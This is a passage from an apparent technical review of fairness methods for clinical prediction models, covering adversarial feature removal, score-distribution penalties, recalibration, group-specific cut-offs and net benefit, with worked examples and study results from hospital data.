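*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes gradient reversal, a simple way to program this. A gradient is the rate at which a loss changes as a parameter increases, and training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back to the encoder. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015)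 uses the same layer. Both papers aim to make features look alike in two data sources, so that a classifier trained on labelled cases from one also works on the other. For fairness, the sensitive attribute replaces the data source. The technique is still in use, for example in *Stride-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray model.

Some features help both the disease head and the adversary, and whether training strengthens or weakens them depends on λ. Suppose that increasing one encoder parameter lowers L_disease at a rate of 0.2 and L_group at a rate of 0.5. The encoder's combined gradient for that parameter is then −0.2 + 0.5λ. At λ = 0.2 the gradient is −0.1, so training increases the parameter. At λ = 1 it is +0.3, so training decreases the parameter even though this makes the diagnosis worse.

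### Removing all group information, or only within a diagnosis

In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), the adversary receives only the features, so it cannot predict a patient's group when the features have the same distribution in every group. In the class-conditional version (CDANN), these distributions need to match only among patients with the same diagnosis. One way to achieve this is to also give the adversary the true diagnosis, which developers have during training.

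The difference between DANN and CDANN matters when prevalence differs between groups, as in the running example (20% in group A, 10% in group B). Even if an encoder's features contain only the true diagnosis, they help predict the group, because group B makes up 11% of the ill patients (200 of 1,800) and 22% of the well ones (1,800 of 8,200). DANN therefore trains the encoder to obscure the diagnosis. CDANN does not penalize these features, because its adversary is already given the diagnosis and the features add no further information about the group.

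Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, set out the consequences. If DANN succeeds completely, the scores also have the same distribution in every group, which is demographic parity. Any classifier that satisfies demographic parity obeys

e_A + e_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

where e is the share of a group's patients that the model misclassifies and p is the group's prevalence. In the example, the two error rates must add up to at least 10 percentage points. The model could classify A perfectly, flag 20% of both groups and raise 200 false alarms in B. Or it could classify B perfectly, flag 10% of both groups and miss 800 ill patients in A. The first option has the fewest errors overall, so a model trained for accuracy would place the whole cost on the smaller group.

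DANN also conflicts with equalised odds when prevalence differs between groups. It pushes the model to flag the same share of each group, and that share is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's prevalence. If two groups have the same true and false positive rates but different prevalence, their flagged shares match only when TPR equals FPR, which is no better than guessing. CDANN produces equalised odds if it succeeds completely, but it loses calibration for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues proved. It can also hide clinical differences. If ill patients in one group tend to have more advanced disease, matching features across groups makes the same features represent different severity in each.

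Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on five tabular datasets and two CheXpert tasks. They widened the difference in prevalence by removing half of the positive cases from the group that had fewer of them (women, in CheXpert). The results below come from fair normalizing flows, the method that removed the most group information. To measure how much remained, the researchers trained new classifiers, called probes, to predict the group from the finished features.

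| Data | Features made alike | AUROC for the label | AUROC of the probe for the group | Gap in share flagged | Equalised odds gap | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | No | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Dutch census | Across groups (as in DANN) | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Dutch census | Within each label (as in CDANN) | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| X-rays, lung oedema | No | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
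| X-rays, lung oedema | Across groups (as in DANN) | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| X-rays, lung oedema | Within each label (as in CDANN) | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The census results match the theory closely. On the X-rays, making features more alike across groups reduced accuracy only slightly and halved the equalised odds gap. The probe still reached 0.62, so the group information was only partly removed, and the researchers suspect that earlier successes of such methods also came from partial removal. The ordinary network had encoded sex far more strongly than the diagnosis required, so much of that information could be removed with little loss of accuracy.

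Calibration did worsen on the X-rays. The difference between the sexes in the calibration intercept rose from 0.09 to 0.80 with the DANN goal and to 0.58 with the CDANN goal. A difference of 0.80 means that the correction needed to the odds differs between men and women by a factor of about 2.2. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer the DANN goal when labels are available and prevalence differs.

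### Penalising the distance between score distributions

A penalty needs no second network. Training minimises

average loss + λ × R

where R measures how far apart the groups' scores are. The simplest version compares means. For demographic parity, R is the sum, over all groups, of the squared difference between the group's mean score and the overall mean. If the scores in the example are calibrated, the means are 0.20 in A, 0.10 in B and 0.18 overall, so R = 0.02² + 0.08² = 0.0068. Even a perfect model would therefore pay a penalty. For equal opportunity, the formula compares only the scores of ill patients. For equalised odds, it compares the ill and the well separately and adds the results.

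Two groups can have equal means and very different scores. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of the other group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. Both means are 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects such differences by comparing pairs of scores:

MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

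A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two scores and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With σ = 0.3, the example gives 1 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35. With this measure, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

At λ = 0, training is ordinary ERM. Raising λ penalizes group differences more heavily. For example, a change that lowers the average loss by 0.01 and raises R by 0.002 improves the training objective only while λ is below 5. A model that gives every patient the same score has R = 0 under all these versions, so a very large λ can push training towards a model that doesn't distinguish between patients. *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* uses a smooth approximation to the largest gap, so that many small gaps do not hide a large one.

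### Penalties tested on hospital records

The 2020 study by Pfohl and colleagues tested penalties on 25 combinations of database, outcome and sensitive attribute.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARR (Stanford) | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of at least 7 days, readmission within 30 days | Age, sex, race or ethnicity | 9 |
| Optum (US insurance claims) | 8,074,571 | Stay of at least 7 days, readmission within 30 days | Age, sex | 4 |
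| MIMIC-III (Boston intensive care) | 26,170 | Intensive care stay over 3 days, the same over 7 days, death in intensive care, death in hospital | Age, sex, race or ethnicity | 12 |

For each combination, the team trained neural networks with six penalties: demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, each with the mean version and the MMD version. They tried ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10. (Zhang and colleagues later varied λ in a similar way on chest X-rays.)

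Before any penalty, the models were well calibrated but ranked patients by risk more accurately in some groups than in others. For readmission on STARR, AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White, 0.77 for Hispanic and 0.78 for Asian patients, but average predicted risk was within one percentage point of the observed rate in every group.

With few exceptions, raising λ on the equal opportunity and equalised odds penalties steadily worsened performance in every group, including those that performed worst to begin with. Some demographic parity penalties did similar damage, some changed performance little, and a few improved it for one or more groups. The table gives three results for readmission on STARR, all with MMD penalties. "Violation" is the distance between each group's score distribution and the overall one, summed over groups.

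| Groups | Penalty | Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | Demographic parity, λ = 3.6 | AUROC for Black patients | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Age | Equal opportunity, λ = 10 | Violation of demographic parity | 0.041 | 0.001 |
| Sex | Equal opportunity, λ = 10 | Violation of equal opportunity | 0.0056 | 0.0069 |

The gain for Black patients is the most encouraging result, but it is one of the best among many comparisons, and the test set contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients. In the age example, AUROC fell sharply in every age group. If the scores bunched together, that would explain both this fall and why the differences between groups nearly disappeared. In the sex example, the difference that the penalty was meant to reduce grew instead.

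The equal opportunity and equalised odds penalties generally worsened calibration within groups. Each penalty sometimes created new differences in calibration between groups, but the large ones affected only a few groups. The penalties usually made the model worse at ranking ill patients from one group above well patients from another. In some cases the groups' results converged because at least one group's improved while others' got worse.

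The study's design may overstate the harm from the penalty, because the researchers tuned network size and learning rate without a penalty and reused those settings when they added one. They also note that setting a limit on the group difference might have reduced accuracy less than adding a penalty to the loss.

### A more favourable result in COVID-19 screening

In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) report that adversarial training made a COVID-19 screening model fairer with almost no loss of performance. The model used blood tests and vital signs from emergency patients. The team trained it at Oxford's hospitals and tested it on later Oxford patients and at three other English hospital trusts.

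Their adversary sees only the model's score and the true COVID-19 status, and tries to predict the patient's ethnicity. The target is therefore equalised odds, as in CDANN, but for the score and not the internal features. The predictor minimises

L_P + L_P / L_A − α × L_A

where L_P is its own loss, L_A is the adversary's loss and α plays the role of λ. The middle term is large when the adversary is accurate, and the researchers added it to steer the early part of training.

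They measured fairness across several ethnic groups using the standard deviation of the groups' true and false positive rates. The table gives it in percentage points, first for the ordinary model and then for the adversarial one.

| Test hospitals | COVID-19 cases | Spread of true positive rates | Spread of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 2,012 | 3.87 / 2.24 | 5.74 / 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 2,005 | 4.90 / 4.80 | 3.61 / 3.61 |
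| Birmingham | 439 | 9.85 / 9.75 | 5.10 / 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 144 | 9.64 / 9.54 | 10.39 / 9.70 |

AUROC rose slightly at Oxford, stayed at 0.894 in Bedfordshire and fell by between 0.003 and 0.010 at the other two trusts. In a second experiment, the adversary predicted the hospital instead of ethnicity. The spread of true positive rates fell from 2.00 to 1.73 points and AUROC from 0.905 to 0.902.

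These results conflict with Pfohl's less than they seem to. Outside Oxford, the spread of true positive rates shrank by only 0.1 points at each trust, so there was little improvement to trade against performance. The spreads also have no confidence intervals, and some groups were tiny. Bedfordshire had 36 Black patients. At the average rate there, four or five of them would have had COVID-19, so one more detection would raise that group's true positive rate by at least 20 points. The adversarial model's scores did differ significantly from the ordinary model's, but in samples this large even a trivial difference is statistically significant.

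The adversary was probably weak. Its only inputs were one score and one label, and about 82% of the pre-pandemic Oxford patients were White. An adversary that ignored its inputs and always predicted the ethnic mix of those patients would have a loss of about 0.69, and a single score leaves little room to improve on that. Yang and colleagues suggest that vague categories such as "Unknown" and "Other" may have hampered it.

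The two studies also checked for different harms. Pfohl and colleagues raised λ over four orders of magnitude and tracked AUROC and calibration within each group. The main COVID-19 results give AUROC for all patients together and omit calibration, so harm to a small ethnic group could go unnoticed. Most likely, a mild correction had little effect, good or bad.

### When removing group information can help

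Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, ask whether removing group information can ever improve predictions. They use the same division of an image as Jones and Glocker, into features that the disease produces (X_Z) and features that group membership produces (X_A). Removal is "effective" if it deletes group information that ordinary training would have kept. It is "harmless" if the remaining features predict the diagnosis in the test data as well as the full image does. Their proof has three steps:

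1. A well-trained ordinary model keeps X_A only if it helps to predict the label. Removal can therefore be effective only if X_A adds information in the training data.
2. Features without group information can depend only on X_Z. Removal can therefore be harmless only if X_A adds nothing in the test data.
3. If the training and test data have the same distribution, X_A cannot add information in one and nothing in the other. Removal is then either ineffective or harmful.

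Most studies split one dataset at random into training and test sets, so both sets have the same distribution. This would explain why adversarial methods rarely beat ERM. However, the proof concerns predictive performance, so a developer who wants equal error rates for their own sake may still accept lower accuracy to get them.

The first step is also an idealisation. The X-ray networks of Parikh and colleagues encoded sex far more strongly than the task needed, with an AUROC of 0.98 even among patients with the same diagnosis. Jones and colleagues accept that removing group information could help a model with too little data or training by ruling out some bad solutions, but they doubt that this matters much for large networks trained on large datasets.

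They tested the argument in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, covering eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. In all eleven, adversarial training matched ERM or did worse in both groups when training and test data came from the same distribution. They then altered the training data for half of the ill patients in one group and left the test data clean. They blurred the images (a presentation disparity), deleted the patients (a prevalence disparity) or relabelled them as healthy (an annotation disparity).

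Adversarial training clearly helped only with the blurred images, and only where a network could easily tell the groups apart, raising accuracy in the altered group. It helped little when patients were deleted or relabelled. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, it substantially lowered accuracy in both. The researchers suggest that group and disease features are more entangled in such images, so removing one damages the other. A class-conditional version showed the same pattern.

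Removing group information is therefore worth trying if the training data contain a group difference that will be absent when the model is used and the group is easy to recognise. DANN's advantage at some outside hospitals is consistent with this. Developers will find it hard to verify that the difference will be absent, because if they had an unbiased test set, they could train on it instead. The biases in the experiment were also artificial, and real ones may be subtler or occur together.

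### Signs that adversarial training has failed

Training can become unstable, because the encoder and the adversary keep undoing each other's progress. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks to judge the sentiment of tweets while hiding the writer's race, which they inferred from dialect and location. At λ = 5, sentiment accuracy never rose above 50%, which is chance. With five adversaries, it stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten, the network did not learn the task at all. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias without demographic labels, reports that adversarial training proved too unstable to be practical in early experiments.

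Features can still reveal group membership when the adversary performs at chance. In the tweet experiment, the adversary's accuracy was 49% after 50 passes. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network of the same design to predict race from the encoder's features. This probe reached 56% accuracy on the same tweets and 59.7% on unseen ones. When the encoder had trained without an adversary, the probe reached 64.5% on the same tweets. On another task, detecting whether a tweet mentioned someone, the probe reached 63.1%. Using five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy on the sentiment task to 54.8%, but no variation removed the information completely. Larger adversaries and higher values of λ helped on some tasks and not on others.

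Adversary accuracy well above chance is also a warning sign, because the adversary may be having little effect on the encoder. Jones and colleagues rejected any λ at which the adversary did better than always guessing the largest group. That check detects a λ that is too small, but a newly trained probe is needed to detect an adversary that is too weak. Parikh and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on patients the model had not seen and reported the most successful one, since a simple probe may miss what a more flexible one can find.

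The probe also has to match the goal, so it should predict the group among all patients for DANN and among patients with the same diagnosis for CDANN. On a dataset of adult incomes, making features alike across groups lowered an overall probe's AUROC from 0.93 to 0.58, but a probe within each income class still reached 0.85. With CDANN, an overall probe should stay somewhat above chance if prevalence differs between groups. In the running example, the true diagnosis alone predicts the group with an AUROC of 0.55, so a developer who insisted on 0.50 would remove the disease signal.

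## Recalibration and group-specific thresholds after training

The remaining corrections leave the model as it is and change only how a hospital uses its scores. Papers use the word "recalibration" for two such methods. One remaps the scores within each group until they match observed risk. The other gives each group its own cut-off so that error rates match. The two can have opposite effects. If the model overestimates risk in group B of the running example, remapping lowers B's scores, so fewer of B's patients reach the shared cut-off and the model misses more than the 40% of ill patients it already missed in that group. Equalising the true positive rates would mean flagging more of B's patients. Neither method changes the ranking within a group much.

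### Remapping scores to observed risk

Remapping requires patients from each group whose outcomes are known and whom the model has not seen in training. Platt scaling, also called logistic recalibration, fits two numbers to these patients:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(score)

The number a shifts all the group's scores up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. Suppose a model is overconfident in one group, with a = 0 and b = 0.5. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9, and halving the log-odds gives odds of 3, or a risk of 0.75. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.25. Fixing b at 1 leaves only the constant shift, which can repair scores after reweighing. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examines a model in use at a large New York hospital system. It reports that fitting both a and b generally worked better than the shift alone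 and improved calibration across patient subgroups.

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. Suppose B's patients form four equal bands by score, from lowest to highest, with observed illness rates of 4%, 11%, 9% and 24%. The third band's rate is lower than the second's, so the method merges the two and assigns both the average, 10%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it needs more patients than Platt scaling because it estimates each step from only the patients in that band.

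Both methods treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If doctors have missed disease in B and the records show a prevalence of 7% instead of 10%, remapping will lower B's scores to match the records. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust scores without asking why they are wrong. Its examples come from the Framingham model of heart disease, developed on a mostly white population. The model overestimated risk in Japanese American men, Hispanic men and Native American women, and underestimated it in Indigenous Australians. In both cases the researchers replaced the average risk factors and disease rates with local ones and did not discuss the cause of the errors.

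### Many overlapping groups

A 70-year-old Black woman belongs to several groups at once, and a separate Platt curve for women, for Black patients and for people over 65 would give her three different risks. Multicalibration produces a single score that is approximately right in all of them. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Divide each group's patients into bands of predicted risk, such as 0 to 10%.
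2. In each band, compare the average prediction with the observed rate of illness.
3. Where the two differ by more than a tolerance, α, shift the predictions in that band towards the observed rate.
4. Repeat until no band exceeds the tolerance, because a shift for one group can disturb another.

The developer also sets a minimum group size, so that the algorithm does not adjust predictions to fit chance variation in tiny groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* uses a tolerance of 1 percentage point and a minimum of 0.1% of the sample, which is 100 people in a sample of 100,000. If the true risk in a group of 100 is 10%, the observed rate is uncertain by about 6 points either way, far more than the tolerance. With 5,000 people, the uncertainty falls to 0.8 points.

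Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, used 5,000 as their minimum. They adapted the algorithm to two established risk tools, the Pooled Cohort Equations for heart attack and stroke and FRAX for bone fractures, and defined groups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history. For each tool, the data came from more than a million members of Clalit, an Israeli health provider. Both tools were well calibrated overall but poorly in many groups. Recalibration reduced the variation between groups in the ratio of predicted to observed cases by 98.8% for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 94.3% for FRAX.

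The recalibration algorithm was tested on the 30% of each cohort that had not been used to fit it. But the review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* points out that these patients belonged to the same Clalit population. Few hospitals also have a million patients to fit the corrections on.

Kapash, Barda and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models*, tested multiaccuracy, a weaker goal, on populations that differed from the development data. It requires each group's average prediction to match its average risk overall, but not within each band of predicted risk. In two experiments, one with a change of place and time and one with a change in migration, the method reduced the average multiaccuracy error by 71.8% on the new population. A group can meet this requirement even if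 the model overestimates its low risks and underestimates its high ones, so the result provides little evidence about calibration at a particular treatment threshold.

The same approach can use published statistics as its target. *Developing a COVID-19 mortality risk prediction model* adjusted a baseline model until its predictions matched the reported death rates for each age and sex group, because no individual records of COVID-19 deaths were available. The researchers had planned to do the same for patients with other illnesses but judged the published figures too unreliable.

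### A separate cut-off for each group

To equalise true positive rates, a developer chooses a target rate and moves each group's cut-off until that share of the group's ill patients scores above it. In the running example, A already has a true positive rate of 80%. Assume that lowering B's cut-off to match this rate raises B's false positive rate from 5% to 14%. The model then detects 160 of B's 200 ill patients instead of 120, but false alarms in B rise from 90 to 252 and overall accuracy falls from 88.7% to 87.5%. The share of B's positive results that are correct falls from 57% (120 of 210) to 39% (160 of 412).

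Equal opportunity now holds, but equalised odds does not, because A's false positive rate is still 10% and B's is higher. Bringing B to 80% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate would require a model that ranks B's patients better, since changing the cut-off only moves B along its existing ROC curve.

Some commercial products show only an alert, not the underlying score. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, show that a hospital can still equalise the rates by randomly reversing some of the model's answers, with probabilities that depend on the group. This is a poor substitute for the score because it flags many well patients. To find half of the 80 ill patients the model misses in group B, the hospital would have to flag half of everyone the model clears in that group, including 855 well patients.

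| Correction for group B | True / false positive rate | Ill patients found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% / 5% | 120 | 90 |
| Lower cut-off | 80% / 14% | 160 | 252 |
| Random reversal of negative answers | 80% / 52.5% | 160 | 945 |

These figures assume that the developer knows the rates exactly. Hardt and colleagues make the same assumption and explicitly ignore sampling error. In practice, the developer estimates the rates from a tuning set, and only the ill patients in it count towards the true positive rate. With n ill patients, the 95% margin of error for a rate r is about

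1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n)

With 50 ill patients and a measured true positive rate of 60%, the margin of error is 14 percentage points either way. B's true rate could be anywhere between 46% and 74%, and at 74% most of the gap the developer set out to correct would not exist. The new cut-off is uncertain too. If 40 of the 50 ill patients score above it, the true positive rate on future patients could plausibly be between 69% and 91%. Reducing the margin around 60% to 5 points requires about 370 ill patients, which at B's prevalence means 3,700 patients with known outcomes.

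### Equalised odds by coin toss

Equal opportunity needs only one ordinary cut-off per group. Equalised odds is harder to reach because the groups' ROC curves may not cross at a useful point. Hardt and colleagues solve this with a randomised cut-off. A group gets a strict and a lenient cut-off. The model flags everyone above the strict one, nobody below the lenient one, and patients between them with a fixed probability.

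Suppose B stays at 80% and 14%, and the developer wants A to match. A strict cut-off gives A rates of 60% and 4%. Assume that a lenient one gives 92% and 20%. If the model flags patients between the two with a probability of 62.5%, A's rates are

true positive rate = 60% + 0.625 × (92% − 60%) = 80%

false positive rate = 4% + 0.625 × (20% − 4%) = 14%

Equalised odds now holds exactly, but through levelling down. Group A previously had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of only 10%. It now has 896 false alarms instead of 640, and no more of its ill patients are found. The coin toss determines the result for 1,536 of A's patients, 512 of them ill, and 192 of those ill patients are sent away.

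The developer could choose another shared pair of rates, but not one above the lower of the two ROC curves. Hardt and colleagues write that the worst-served group therefore determines the performance of the whole system. They see this as an advantage because it gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data on that group. Their main example is lending, where a bank loses money when it makes worse decisions. In a hospital, much of the harm from worse decisions falls on group A's patients, who have no control over the data.

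Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023), in *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, object that randomised cut-offs treat nearly identical people very differently. In the example, a patient in A just below the lenient cut-off has no chance of a positive result, while one just above it has a 62.5% chance. No patient in B has a 62.5% chance, whatever their score. An ordinary cut-off also separates patients with similar scores, but it always gives the same patient the same result.

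### When the guideline is a level of risk

Many treatment guidelines give the risk level above which treatment is worthwhile. US guidelines on statins, which lower cholesterol, use thresholds of 7.5% and 20% for the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Foryciarz (2021), in *The Meaning of Thresholds*, explains that above 7.5%, the expected benefit exceeds the harm for people without diabetes, existing cardiovascular disease or raised cholesterol. If a hospital lowers the threshold for one group to 5% to equalise error rates, it will treat people in that group with risks between 5% and 7.5%, for whom the expected harm exceeds the benefit according to the guideline.

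Even a perfectly calibrated model with one cut-off can have very unequal error rates across groups. Suppose that everyone in the running example has a risk of either 55% or 5%, that the model predicts each patient's risk correctly, and that the guideline recommends treatment above 20%.

| Risk | Group A | Group B | Treat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2,400 patients, 1,320 ill | 200 patients, 110 ill | Yes |
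| 5% | 5,600 patients, 280 ill | 1,800 patients, 90 ill | No |

The true positive rate is 82.5% in A (1,320 of 1,600) and 55% in B (110 of 200), and the false positive rates are 17% in A and 5% in B. Patients with the same risk get the same decision in both groups. The error rates differ because a larger share of B's ill patients come from the large low-risk category. To raise B's true positive rate to 82.5%, the hospital would have to treat another 1,100 of B's patients at 5% risk, of whom 1,045 are well, while turning away A's patients at the same risk.

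The research behind Foryciarz's account compared an ordinary version of the Pooled Cohort Equations with one recalibrated for each group and one trained to satisfy equalised odds. Recalibration improved agreement with the guideline at one of the two thresholds for each group but widened the differences in error rates. The equalised odds version narrowed those differences by making the predicted risks wrong, including at the treatment thresholds.

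A group-specific cut-off can also apply the guideline's 7.5% risk threshold. If patients in one group who score 10% have an actual risk of 7.5%, the right cut-off for that group is a score of 10%, which has the same effect as remapping the scores. Group-specific cut-offs conflict with the guideline only when the aim is to equalise error rates.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Net benefit puts the gains and losses from a cut-off on one scale. If clinicians would treat a patient whose risk is at least t, then

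net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)] / number of patients

The factor t / (1 − t) is the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a missed case, where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 7.5% it is 0.081, so finding one ill patient justifies up to 12 false alarms. At 20% it is 0.25, so finding one ill patient justifies up to four.

Lowering B's cut-off in the running example found 40 more ill patients and produced 162 more false alarms, so the 202 newly flagged patients have an average risk of 19.8%. If treatment is worthwhile at a risk of 7.5% or more, the change is equivalent to finding 27 more ill patients with no additional false alarms. If the treatment threshold is 20%, the change makes almost no net difference. If it is 30%, the change does harm equivalent to missing 29 more ill patients. The gap in true positive rates is the same in all three cases, so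 it can't be used to tell whether the change helps or harms patients.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) adapted this measure to statins in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. They assumed that a statin lowers everyone's risk by the same proportion, 27.5%, so treatment lowers a 7.5% risk by about 2.1 percentage points. If the guideline threshold of 7.5% is right, the harms and inconvenience of treatment are also equivalent to about 2.1 points. A person at 5% risk gains only 1.4 points and would be worse off with treatment.

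The study used US insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin treatment. It compared ordinary training on all patients with alternatives that included separate models for each group, GroupDRO and several penalties. Some alternatives slightly improved net benefit for some groups, but only because their scores were better calibrated at the threshold. Once the researchers adjusted each cut-off for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training did.

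Black patients had the highest incidence of cardiovascular disease and the highest true and false positive rates, and Asian patients had the lowest of all three. A strong equalised odds penalty removed the differences in true and false positive rates by pushing predicted risks towards the average, but this lowered net benefit for every group. Miscalibration caused most of this loss, and adjusting the cut-offs recovered that part. The adjustment also brought back the differences between groups, which were at least as large as in the model trained without the penalty.

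The argument for one risk threshold depends on conditions stated in this 2022 study. Outcomes must be equally well recorded in every group, treatment must have the same benefits and harms at a given risk, and the hospital must be able to treat everyone above the threshold. Even a well-calibrated model can distinguish poorly between ill and well patients in one group, so that group benefits less than it would from a better model.

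When treatment places are limited, some patients above the ideal threshold must go without. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) suggests calculating net benefit separately for each group and comparing the possible sets of cut-offs. The set with the most benefit overall may differ from one that keeps the worst-off group's cut-off closer to the ideal, which helps that group but reduces the total benefit. Group-specific cut-offs here determine who gets a scarce place, and patients below the ideal threshold need not receive treatment they are better off without.

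### Seven methods on eight datasets

*Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* (Dang, Campello and colleagues, 2025) tested seven corrections on eight datasets. Four were medical (diabetes, heart disease, medical expenditure and depression), and the others covered income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing. Combining each dataset with its sensitive attributes gave 17 cases, and the researchers applied every correction to logistic regression, boosted decision trees and neural networks. They measured performance by balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and the F1 score. They measured fairness by the gap in true positive rates and by the equalised odds gap, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

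| Method | What it does | Average result for the treated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Reject option classification | Reverses uncertain predictions, to positive in the disadvantaged group and negative in the other | Narrower gaps, little change in performance |
| PSTA | Moves a group's cut-off until its sensitivity matches that of the whole population | Somewhat narrower gaps, little change in performance |
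| GSTAR | Chooses cut-offs from each group's estimated score distribution | Much narrower gaps, lower performance |
| Equalised odds post-processing | Applies the method of Hardt and colleagues | Much narrower gaps, lower performance |
| Calibrated equalised odds | Equalises the rate of missed cases while trying to preserve calibration | True positive gap unchanged, equalised odds gap wider |
| FACT | Reverses predictions to reach a chosen balance of errors in each group | Both gaps wider, much lower performance |
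| Multiaccuracy boost | Looks for patterns in the model's errors without using the attribute | Narrower gaps, much lower performance on medical data |

The type of model mattered less than the data. GSTAR performed poorly on medical datasets where one outcome was rare and the disadvantaged group was small, probably because it had too few patients to estimate that group's scores. Calibrated equalised odds did better on these datasets than it did on average. It and the method of Hardt and colleagues most often beat a simple baseline there, which progressively altered the model's predictions until the gap closed.

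Dang and colleagues recommend reject option classification and PSTA as the most balanced choices. Reject option classification needs caution in medicine because it changes some positive results in the better-served group to negative, an example of the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues describe. Balanced accuracy can stay the same even when some ill patients lose a correct diagnosis. The comparison also leaves out calibration.

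Correcting for one attribute sometimes widened the gap for another. For example, if a developer lowers the cut-off for women from 0.5 to 0.4, and more white women than other women score between the two, the change mostly benefits white women and can widen a gap between ethnic groups. Reject option classification widened the equalised odds gap for an untreated attribute in 36% of cases, and PSTA did so in 18%. For the true positive gap, the highest rates were 11% for reject option classification and 10% for GSTAR. Gaps widened more often in the medical datasets, where sensitive attributes were more often negatively correlated. A developer who sets cut-offs by sex therefore also has to check the results by age and race.

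New York City's public hospital system came to a different conclusion about reject option classification in 2025. It examined two models in its electronic records, one predicting urgent visits for asthma and one predicting unplanned readmissions, and corrected the first by race and ethnicity and the second by type of insurance. It required gaps between groups in the rate of missed cases to be below 5 percentage points, the loss of accuracy to be below 10%, and the change in the number of alerts to be below 20%. Group-specific cut-offs met all three conditions, but reject option classification did not. The limit on alerts is useful because staff have to respond to each one, and neither accuracy nor the gap measures that workload.

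### Missing attributes and the law

If a patient's record lacks the group label that these corrections need, a developer can infer it. A common American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates race from a person's surname and address using census data. It works badly for people who changed their surname after marrying someone of another race.

Errors in the group attribute can conceal a gap. Suppose an inference method assigns 10% of each group in the running example to the other, regardless of their scores. Because A is much larger, the patients labelled B include 160 ill people from A as well as 180 from B. The true positive rate is 69% among patients labelled B and 80% among those labelled A, so a gap of 20 percentage points looks like one of about 10. The hospital would also apply B's lower cut-off to 800 patients from A and fail to apply it to 200 patients from B.

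Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, are more optimistic about inferred attributes. They tested six corrections on three non-medical datasets and found that correcting with a reasonably accurate inferred attribute gave fairer results than not correcting, with similar balanced accuracy. A pre-processing method that makes each feature's distribution similar across groups was the least sensitive to inference errors. They also describe earlier work in which inference models with almost the same accuracy, 82% to 85%, distorted the measured gap by different amounts because they made mistakes about different people. A developer should therefore compare the inferred attribute with patients' own answers in a sample, separately for each group.

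Leaving race out on principle also has drawbacks. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives the example of diabetes, which is more common in some groups than in others at the same age and weight. A model without race advises some Asian, Black and Hispanic patients against screening that would benefit them, and recommends screening to some white patients who can expect to be worse off for it. The loss per patient is often small, because the decisions that change mostly affect patients near the threshold, for whom screening and not screening are about equally good.

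In the United States, a 2024 rule implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits healthcare providers that receive federal funds from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use to support patient care decisions. Providers must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule does not ban race as an input. It also does not specify whether a race-specific cut-off counts as reducing discrimination or as discriminating, so a hospital that adopts one needs a documented clinical reason and legal advice.

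## Comparisons on medical images

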